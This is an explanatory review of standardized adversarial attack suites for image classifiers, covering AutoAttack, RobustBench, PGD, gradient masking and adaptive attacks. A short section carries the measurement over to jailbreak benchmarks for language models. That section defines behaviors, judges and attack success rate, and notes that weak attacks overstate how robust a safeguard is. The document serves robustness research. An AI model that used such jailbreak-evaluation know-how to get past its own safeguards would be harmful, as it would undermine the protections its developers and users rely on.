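# Standardized attack suites for testing robustness: AutoAttack, RobustBench and the search for a jailbreak equivalent

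## How attacks measure robustness, and why image researchers wanted a standard one

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have written thousands of papers on the problem since 2013. Many propose a defense, such as a new way of training the classifier or a filter that cleans the picture first. Researchers who propose a defense usually attack it themselves and report how well it worked.

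A standardized attack suite tests every defense with the same attacks and settings, so developers don't choose the attacks used on their own defenses and readers can compare the results. For images, the usual suite is AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks with every setting fixed in advance. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as the minimal test for any new defense. Researchers are still looking for an equivalent for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It is an open question whether a fixed suite would give them a trustworthy minimum test or lead them to skip the harder work of designing attacks for each defense. Image researchers faced the same question first, after several years in which most of their robustness figures turned out to be wrong.

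### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim of robustness means little until someone states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used set of guidelines, calls this statement the threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. A white-box attacker can see the network's weights and compute with them, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the output. The guidelines advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, as cryptographers do with ciphers, where only the key stays secret.

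Researchers define the attacker's capabilities by how far the attacker may change the picture. In the most studied threat model, no color value of any pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, so a value on the scale from 0 to 255 may go up or down by at most 8. Researchers chose the limit so that the picture's true class stays the same. If they allowed changes of half the scale, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same gray square, and no classifier could do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers don't respect this limit, but they defend it on the grounds that a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

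*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model permits. Checking every change directly is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, and each can take up to 17 settings within the limit, so the number of permitted pictures can have about 3,780 digits. Computing the exact answer is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so the time needed by any known general method grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Random sampling can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

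Researchers therefore run an attack and count the pictures it fails to break. If it breaks 400 out of 1,000, the true robust accuracy is at most 60%. This is only an upper bound, because a better attack might break 300 more. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving, for a given picture, that no permitted change succeeds. That bound is often far below the truth, especially when certification played no part in the network's training, so Croce and colleagues left it out of their benchmark. That leaves the accuracy measured under attack, which is too high by an unknown margin that widens as the attack gets weaker.

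### Projected gradient descent

Most of this literature starts from one white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about the picture; the usual choice is cross-entropy, the same quantity that training tries to reduce. Starting from a random point within the permitted distance of the original picture, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, whose sign shows for each color value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker then moves every value by a small step in the harmful direction. Any value that has now strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, which is the "projection" in the name. The attacker repeats the computation from the new point, for perhaps 20 rounds or perhaps 1,000, and finally checks whether the classifier errs. In symbols,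 one round is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

where y is the correct class, L the loss, α the step size and Π the return to the permitted range. A simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε and stops.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, also used PGD for defense. They made adversarial examples during training and taught the network to classify them correctly, a method known as adversarial training. They then attacked one such CIFAR-10 network in many ways, always within the 8/255 limit. Some of these attacks were transfer attacks, which used pictures prepared against a different network.

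| Attack on the same network | Where the attacker computed the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| FGSM | A separate copy with adversarial training | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separate copy with adversarial training | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |

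A researcher who had run only the transfer attack from an ordinary network would have reported that adversarial examples lowered this model's accuracy by about one point. Twenty steps of PGD on the network itself cut its accuracy by almost half. All six attacks give valid upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the true figure could be lower than 45.8%.

### The same measurement on language models

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes a jailbreak as an attack in which an adversarial user designs prompts that get objectionable content out of the model anyway. A jailbreak benchmark begins with a list of harmful requests, which researchers call behaviors. The attacker writes or computes a prompt for each behavior and sends it to the model. Researchers can check an attack on an image classifier against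 the test image's correct label, but a chatbot's answer has no such label, so a judge, which is either a classifier or another language model, has to decide whether the answer is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of behaviors for which the attack obtains a response that the judge marks as harmful.

ASR counts the attacker's successes, whereas robust accuracy counts the failures, so a measured ASR is a lower bound on the worst case rather than an upper bound. If an attack succeeds on 20 behaviors out of 100, the best possible attack succeeds on at least 20, provided that the judge made no mistakes. A weak attack makes a defense look stronger than it is, by producing a robust accuracy that is too high for an image classifier or an ASR that is too low for a jailbreak. A "2% ASR" reported for a new safeguard may therefore overstate its robustness, as the 86.0% in the table may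 for an image classifier.

### Gradient masking

An attack can be weak because someone ran it for too few steps or because the defense interferes with the gradient. PGD follows the gradient, so a defense can stop it by making the gradient useless, even though misclassified images still exist within the limit and another search method could find them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it often happens by accident.

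Croce and Hein show that an attack can fail simply because a network's raw scores are very large. The probability assigned to the correct class is then so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. On one published CIFAR-10 model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. They then divided all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the classifier's decisions, and the same attack measured its robustness much more accurately.

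Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defenses whose design has this effect and showed how to bypass them. Some defenses contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding each color value to a few levels. The attacker runs the defense unchanged to get the prediction, but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defenses add randomness, for instance by resizing every picture by a random amount, and the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Others put the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. The attacker then rewrites the problem in different variables to avoid differentiating through those rounds.

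Attack results can also reveal masking. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks do better, something is wrong with the white-box attack. Results are equally suspicious if one step works better than many, or if a looser limit brings no extra successes. One of the defenses in the study, thermometer encoding, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under a white-box attack. A black-box attack using pictures prepared on another model had already lowered that to 67%, which should have been a warning. Using a smooth approximation of the encoding, Athalye and colleagues lowered it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

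### Adaptive attacks and the broken defenses of 2018 to 2020

Such an attack is adaptive. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using full knowledge of the defense and restricted only by the threat model. PGD at its default settings does not qualify, however many steps it takes.

Their study covered all nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof and were accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main venues. Two of them, both forms of adversarial training, held up. The other seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. Peer review had missed these flaws, and most of the field's apparent progress that year was undone within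 weeks.

The 2019 guidelines were largely a response to this. Carlini and colleagues argue that even the best existing attacks are poor evidence about a new defense, because people tuned them against old ones. They ask researchers to double the number of attack steps and see whether the result changes, to try attacks that need no gradient, and above all to ask what could defeat the particular defense and then do it. They also warn against following their own checklist mechanically, because its items are neither necessary nor sufficient and some useless defenses would satisfy all of them. They estimate that only one paper set out to re-test earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, so nearly everything depended on researchers trying hard to break their own new defenses.

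Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defense papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defenses they selected from the three leading machine learning conferences, using only existing techniques. They reported every defense they selected, but they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate across the field.

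The attacks reduced accuracy by different amounts. One defense, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the network's scores jump when the image changes slightly, so the gradient at any point is accurate only very close to that point. Its designers had run gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps, along with transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, and reported 50.0% accuracy for their version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random nearby points at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. Accuracy fell less, from 55% to 37%, for a defense built from one detector network per class.

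Tramèr and colleagues found that the original adaptive tests had often missed all this because people took an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense and applied it unchanged to their own. An attack reused this way is no longer adaptive, because it wasn't designed for the new defense. Their general point, which they informally call a no-free-lunch theorem, is that for any given attack, somebody can build a non-robust defense that stops it.

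### Averages, the worst case and the wish for a standard

An early attempt to compare defenses made matters worse. DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented at a major security conference in 2019, tested many attacks against many defenses and ranked the results. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found that it prepared its attacks on undefended models and replayed them on the defended ones, the weakest kind of test in the table above. Some attacks also contained errors. On handwritten digits, DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM, but Carlini rewrote the attack and got 66% on the same model. The faulty attack understated the success rate by more than half, which shows why a measured success rate is only a lower bound on an image model's vulnerability.

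His most lasting objection is that DEEPSEC averaged its scores over attacks. If one attack breaks 50 of 100 pictures and another breaks 10 different ones, the average robust accuracy is 70%, and the stronger attack alone gives 50%. But an attacker can try both on every picture, so the worst-case robust accuracy is only 40%. Adding a third attack that never works raises the average to 80%, although the model is no safer, while the worst-case figure stays the same. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend the worst-case figure. They count a picture as broken if any attack breaks it, and then average over pictures.

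DEEPSEC even averaged across threat models. Carlini observed that its "60% robustness" describes an attacker who picks a threat model at random, then an attack at random, and fails 60% of the time, but nobody attacks a system that way. The averages also ranked the wrong defense first on CIFAR-10, since that defense had already proved weaker under direct attack than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training.

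By 2020, readers of a defense paper could not rely on the researchers' own attacks or on the one large independent comparison. Croce and Hein wrote that it had become very difficult to judge a new defense without an independent test, and that even people who tried to follow the guidelines could get the evaluation wrong. They blamed the lack of a protocol that works reliably without being tuned for each new defense, and built AutoAttack to provide one.

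Tramèr and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same failures. They argue that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can comprehensively evaluate a defense. They had some evidence for this, since AutoAttack, run on four of their thirteen defenses, had only partly broken two that their hand-built attacks broke completely. The two positions are compatible in principle, because Croce and Hein asked for a minimum test and expressly did not claim to have the ultimate attack, while Tramèr and colleagues accept non-adaptive attacks as a sanity check. They disagree about how much weight a passing result deserves. Tramèr and colleagues want researchers to base their evaluation solely on adaptive attacks and move the rest to an appendix.

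## AutoAttack: four attacks with every setting fixed

Two researchers can run PGD on the same network and report different accuracies, because each has to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss. Croce and Hein traced many of PGD's failures to the step size and the loss. They automated the choice of step size and designed a new loss, which gave them two improved versions of PGD. AutoAttack combines these with two existing attacks that search in other ways. The user supplies only the network, the pictures and the limit ε.

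### Two faults in PGD

Standard PGD uses a fixed step size, but the best size varies between networks. Croce and Hein tested several step sizes on a series of CIFAR-10 defenses, each time with 100 steps and five restarts. The defense of Mustafa and colleagues (2019) kept 17.0% accuracy when the step was a tenth of ε, but only 4.4% when it was twice ε. On the defense of Chan and colleagues (2020), the small step worked better, leaving 1.9% accuracy compared with 9.7% for the large one. Using either size alone would overestimate the robustness of one of these defenses, and nobody can tell in advance which size will work best on a new one.

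Running PGD for longer doesn't solve the problem. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the step size is extremely small, and that such a small step size doesn't give better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of a PGD attack's strength, although defense papers often cite it as one.

The other fault lies in the cross-entropy loss. The formula for its gradient shows why very large raw scores defeat PGD:

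∇CE = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

Here z_y is the raw score, or logit, of the correct class, p_y is its probability, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. For example, a network might give three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the three terms have weights of −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016, and the attacker gets a usable direction. Multiplying all the logits by 100 lowers the probability of the second class to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The single-precision arithmetic that most networks use rounds a number that small to zero. All three weights then become zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

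Both faults affected a network by Pang and colleagues (2020), who had reported 31.4% robust accuracy. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) ran PGD on it with the cross-entropy loss and measured 90.2%, whether the step was a tenth of ε or half of it. When they divided the logits by a million, the accuracy fell to 12.9% with the smaller step and 2.5% with the larger one. PGD showed that the network had almost no robustness only when they used both the rescaled logits and the larger step.

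### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD leaves the user one setting, the number of steps, and AutoAttack fixes that too. The first step has size 2ε, which is enough to carry a color value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Each later round combines an ordinary PGD step with part of the previous move:

z = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + 0.75 · (z − x(t)) + 0.25 · (x(t) − x(t−1)) ]

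The point z is where ordinary PGD would go next. Auto-PGD moves three quarters of the way to z and adds a quarter of its previous move, a technique called momentum. This keeps some of the earlier direction while the steps are still large.

At certain checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

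- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint this means 16 steps or fewer out of 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the attack has not found a higher loss since then. This condition catches a search that moves in circles, where the loss keeps rising and falling back without reaching a new high.

After halving the step, the attack restarts from the best point it has found. Large early steps explore the whole permitted range, and small later ones refine the most promising point. The step can halve at most eight times in 100 rounds, from 2ε down to ε/128. If the user allows more rounds, the checkpoints move further apart and the exploration lasts longer. The loss then rises more slowly at first but ends up higher.

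Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models, giving every attack the same budget. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small, with Auto-PGD leaving 54.00% accuracy and the PGD version that was most often best leaving 54.84%. But the best version of PGD changed from model to model, so a researcher would have had to try all six to find it. Auto-PGD lost mainly on models where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that the defenses in these models distort the gradient, so that PGD with such large steps acts as a partly guided random search.

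### The difference of logits ratio

A classifier's decision doesn't change if someone multiplies all its logits by the same positive number or adds the same number to each. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that ignores these operations too. Their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) is

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits overall. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100), which is still −0.5, although the cross-entropy gradient has vanished by then. Adding 7 to each logit also leaves −0.5.

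The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and becomes positive only when the classifier is wrong. If the attack changes the picture so that the logits become 3.5, 4 and 1, the loss is 0.5/3, or about 0.17, and the attack has succeeded. An older loss by Carlini and Wagner (2017) uses the gap between the logits without dividing it. In the example, this loss equals −2, and −200 after the multiplication, so extreme scaling could in principle still mask its gradient. In Croce and Hein's tests, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner loss was up to 21 points higher than under DLR on the same model, and never more than 5 points lower.

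Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduced average accuracy on the 43 models to 48.53%, 5.5 points lower than with cross-entropy. So on average, changing the loss mattered much more than automating the step size.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR, which pushes the picture toward one particular wrong class t at a time:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator has to change because the target may be the class with the third-highest logit. The original denominator would then equal the numerator, and the loss would be −1 whatever the attack did. The formula requires at least four classes.

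Targeting one class after another takes more computation than seeking any error, but it usually finds more errors. Croce and Hein compared a targeted attack, aimed at nine classes in turn, with five restarts of the untargeted DLR attack. They used models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes). The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of 36 models. On one of those 35, accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one.

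### The four attacks

| Attack | Access | What it searches for | Budget per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | White-box | Any wrong class within ε | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | White-box | Nine wrong classes in turn, within ε | 9 × 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | White-box | The smallest change that crosses into each of nine classes | 9 × 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Black-box, with class scores | Any wrong class within ε | 5,000 queries |

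The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so every wrong class is a target.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision, and it succeeds if that change is within ε. As Croce and Hein describe it, the attack treats the classifier as linear near the current picture, so the boundary between two classes becomes a flat plane. It finds the valid picture on the plane nearest to the current picture and the one nearest to the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two, slightly past the plane. The weight on the second keeps the search near the original. When the classifier's answer changes, the attack goes back a tenth of the way toward the original and continues from there, so it follows the boundary toward smaller changes.

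FAB has no step size, because the distance to the plane determines each move. Multiplying the logits by a constant doesn't move the plane, so it doesn't affect the attack. On the network by Pang and colleagues, FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without any of the corrections that PGD needed. FAB treats every defense alike, so despite its name it isn't an adaptive attack in the usual sense. The original version needs gradients for every class at every step, which is too slow for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so AutoAttack uses a version that targets one class at a time.

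*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it. It uses random search, one of the simplest optimization methods. The attack first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each color is shifted up or down by ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each color inside it to one end of the permitted range, and queries the classifier. If the correct class's lead over the best wrong class has shrunk, the attack keeps the square; otherwise it discards it. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, which in AutoAttack's settings runs from 29 pixels wide to 4 on a CIFAR-10 picture, itself 32 pixels wide. The attack tries only the two ends of the range because successful changes usually lie there.

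Croce and Hein combine such different attacks for two reasons. First, any one of them can fail badly on some network, but at least one worked well on every network they tested. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was the most reliable. The accuracy it left was never more than 12 points above that left by the best single attack, while each of the other three trailed the best by more than 50 points on some model. Second, attacks with similar overall results may break different images, so counting their successes together lowers the accuracy further. Croce and Hein chose the four attacks themselves, whereas the later program AutoAE builds its ensembles by automated search.

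The attacks run in the order of the table, each on only the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each attack contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in *Less is More?* (2025). On three robust models without gradient masking, the two Auto-PGD attacks produced all or nearly all of the successes. On the largest convolutional network of the three, they reached a success rate of 32.2% with about 1,440 queries per picture. Adding FAB and Square Attack increased this to about 6,680 queries per picture without changing the success rate. The fourth network used k-winners-take-all, the defense that makes a network's scores jump, and there Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

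Melis and colleagues recommend the two Auto-PGD attacks for ordinary robust models and the whole ensemble where researchers suspect gradient masking. This would save most of the computing time, but only works if researchers can tell when a defense masks its gradients. The people who designed the broken defenses of 2018 couldn't, and a standard test is most useful in those cases. Square Attack therefore seems worth the computing time even though it usually adds nothing.

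### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, with the same settings throughout. They used the original networks where they could get them and retrained the others from the published code. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer to the same picture. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8.

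The one exception was a network by Qin and colleagues (2019), which kept 52.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with a reported 52.81%. They had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which took far more computation than AutoAttack. At the other extreme, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a defense for handwritten digits by Taghanaki and colleagues (2019) from a reported 64.25% to zero.

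The corrections also changed the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, the one by Zhang and Xu (2020) had the highest reported accuracy, 68.7%. Under AutoAttack it came 17th, and a network that Carmon and colleagues (2019) trained with additional data came first. Seven of the 25 had higher reported accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network but proved less robust. The table gives the accuracy under each attack for six CIFAR-10 defenses, including one by Wang and Zhang (2019) and the k-winners-take-all network of Xiao and colleagues (2020).

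| Defense | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
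| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Wang and Zhang's network had a reported accuracy of 66.9% under attack, but targeted DLR and FAB each brought it below 30%. Accuracy stayed close to the reported figure under both Square Attack and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, so a researcher who had run only these two, one black-box and one white-box, would have had good reason to believe that figure.

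Square Attack was the weakest of the four on most CIFAR-10 models. But on the nine models for handwritten digits, no other attack did better, even though Square Attack was the only one without access to the weights. That suggests gradient masking and is a reason to keep a black-box attack in the ensemble, although it rarely matters on CIFAR-10.

Several researchers didn't answer Croce and Hein's requests or couldn't supply their models, so the sample leans toward people who share their work. Because some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, differences of a fraction of a point may also mean nothing, but neither problem could explain drops of 30 points.

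Croce and Hein also tested defenses that include randomness, where the same picture can get a different answer each time. For these, they averaged 20 gradients for every step of Auto-PGD, used the untargeted losses, and let Square Attack keep a square only if it helped on average over 20 tries. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the boundary that a slight random variation can restore the correct answer. In nine tests of models from three papers, accuracy was always lower than reported, by more than 10 points in seven cases and more than 25 in three. The accuracy of a defense by Yang and colleagues (2019) that includes adversarial training fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%. Six of the nine comparisons are less exact because Croce and Hein had to estimate the reported figures from plots in the original paper.

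These tests also qualify the claim that the user has nothing to set, because the user must first recognize that a defense is randomized and choose the version of the ensemble that suits it.

### Worst-case scoring on one model

The network of Xiao and colleagues shows how much depends on the way an ensemble combines its results. It classified 79.28% of the test pictures correctly without any attack. Its accuracy fell to 39.99% and 32.34% under the two versions of Auto-PGD and to 20.44% under Square Attack, but FAB didn't lower it at all. A platform that averaged over attacks, as DEEPSEC did, would have reported an accuracy of 43.0% across the four, which isn't far below the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had claimed.

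AutoAttack uses worst-case scoring instead, which gives a robust accuracy of 18.50%. Square Attack alone left 2,044 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly classified, and the other attacks broke 194 of these, leaving 1,850. FAB's failure doubled the gap between the average and the best single attack, but did not raise the worst-case score.

Croce and Hein rightly cite the case as evidence for including a black-box attack, since the jumps in this network's scores hindered the gradient attacks. The case also shows that the fixed budget can be too small. When they gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run, it left only 8.0% accuracy on a sample of 500 pictures. AutoAttack correctly showed that the claim was false, but it still overstated the defense's robustness, which Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced to almost nothing.

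### A minimum test and its use in 2026

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test rather than the ultimate attack. They argue that it suits this role because it worked well on every model they tried, needs no tuning and takes about as much computation as the evaluations researchers were already running. A model's accuracy under AutoAttack is still only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so the test can refute a claim of robustness but can't prove one.

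Croce and Hein could check how close that bound was to the true robust accuracy of one network, which recognizes handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues (2020) had trained the network so that they could prove a lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. Zhang and colleagues' own attack had reduced accuracy only to 96.38%. Few networks come with such a tight guarantee, and AutoAttack's error on this one is weak evidence of its error on others.

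Later researchers found general-purpose attacks stronger than AutoAttack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes one that uses its earlier successes against a model to choose where to start its next search, and stops attacking pictures that seem too hard to break. It lowered accuracy more than existing methods did on every one of nearly 50 defenses, with about a tenth as many steps on average. Like FAB, it is not adaptive in the usual sense, despite its name, because nobody has to redesign it for each new target.

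Even so, AutoAttack remains the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as RobustBench's current standard tool. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes a new defense and reports its accuracy under FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, describing AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation benchmark. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses AutoAttack to compare how much accuracy robust networks gain under attack with how much they lose on ordinary images. Its robust CIFAR-10 models have between 27% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and between 82% and 94% without an attack.

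Researchers who work on mathematical guarantees of robustness also use AutoAttack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports each network's accuracy under AutoAttack beside a certified lower bound, and the network's true robust accuracy lies somewhere between the two.

Some papers change the suite Croce and Hein designed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, on the grounds that it is too weak to threaten the models tested, and runs the other attacks on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test pictures to save computing time. Both decisions are understandable and the paper discloses them, but they make its figures harder to compare with others. A sample of 2,500 pictures adds a random error of about one percentage point. Leaving out an attack can raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. For most robust models the effect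 is probably negligible, as Melis and colleagues' results suggest, but FAB was the strongest of the four attacks on Wang and Zhang's network.

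## RobustBench: a public leaderboard and the defenses it could not judge

A standard attack makes defenses comparable only if someone runs it on all of them in the same way and publishes the results. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench in 2020 to do this. This public website ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy and grew out of an earlier list of AutoAttack results. Several of its creators later helped build JailbreakBench, a leaderboard for language models.

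Tramèr and colleagues had warned that somebody can always build a weak defense that stops a given attack. To address this, RobustBench restricted which defenses could enter, added a warning for doubtful results, and published the results of stronger attacks beside those of AutoAttack. These measures caught some, but not all, of the defenses whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated.

### How the leaderboard works

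Each table on the site covers one dataset and one threat model. On a color scale from 0 to 1, the attacker may change each value by up to 8/255 in the main CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables, and by up to 4/255 in the ImageNet table. Another CIFAR-10 table instead limits the sum of the squared changes to 0.25. A few tables involve no attacker and give the average accuracy on pictures with fog, noise or other common damage. Unlike DEEPSEC, RobustBench does not average scores across threat models.

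To enter a defense, researchers need a public paper and must give the maintainers the trained network, which can stay private. The maintainers then run AutoAttack on it themselves. Researchers who can't share the network yet may submit their own AutoAttack result, but the maintainers mark it as unverified and may remove it later.

With permission, the maintainers also add networks to a public collection, the Model Zoo, from which anyone can load them with two lines of code. The collection also helps people who design attacks, many of whom used to test new attacks on the same two networks, one by Mądry and colleagues. The three best attacks on that network differed by less than a tenth of a point, and Croce and colleagues warned that some attacks might already fit the two networks too closely.

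In 2020 the RobustBench site had a single column for robust accuracy. It now has two, one for accuracy under AutoAttack and one for the lowest accuracy the maintainers know of under any attack. The second column determines the ranking, and anyone may submit results from a stronger attack. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on such submissions, but people didn't send them often enough to keep it up to date. On RobustBench, AutoAttack provides at least one result for every entry, even if nobody designs an attack for that defense.

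The maintainers also became more cautious about what AutoAttack can do alone. In 2020, they claimed on the site that one can estimate robustness accurately "without adaptive attacks" if one restricts the models. In a later version, Croce and colleagues wrote "mostly without adaptive attacks" and described the two methods as complementary. They thus conceded part of Tramèr and colleagues' case, but not the view that an evaluation should rest solely on adaptive attacks.

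### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, the main CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench listed 98 defended networks. *VanillaBench* counts 186 across the four tables that involve an attacker. The top CIFAR-10 entry, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% without one. They trained it on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The best accuracy under attack in late 2020 was 65.87%. Mądry and colleagues' network, with 44.04%, now ranks 79th.

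The site seems to have had few recent updates. None of the 98 entries comes from a paper later than 2024, and the project's latest news item is from May 2022, although the maintainers describe the leaderboard as active. Researchers still use AutoAttack in new papers, so the top entry may no longer be the most robust published network.

For 82 of the 98 networks, the two columns agree. For another 11, the best known attack lowers accuracy by 0.13 points or less, and for one by 0.37. The other four differ by more than two points:

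| Network | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Marked as possibly unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 75.28% | 73.10% | No |
| MeanSparse, added to a network by Peng and colleagues (2023) | 72.08% | 68.94% | No |
| Neural ODE, by Kang and colleagues (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% | Yes |
| k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues | 18.50% | 7.40% | Yes |

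MeanSparse (2024) adds a step to an already trained network to suppress small variations of its internal values around their averages. As measured by AutoAttack, it raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have put it first. But when someone ran Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation of the added step, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. AutoAttack's error was therefore larger than the apparent improvement. The same was true of Peng and colleagues' network, which has 71.07% robust accuracy without MeanSparse, and of a network on the CIFAR-100 table. RobustBench lists that network with MeanSparse at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the better attack, compared with 42.66% without MeanSparse.

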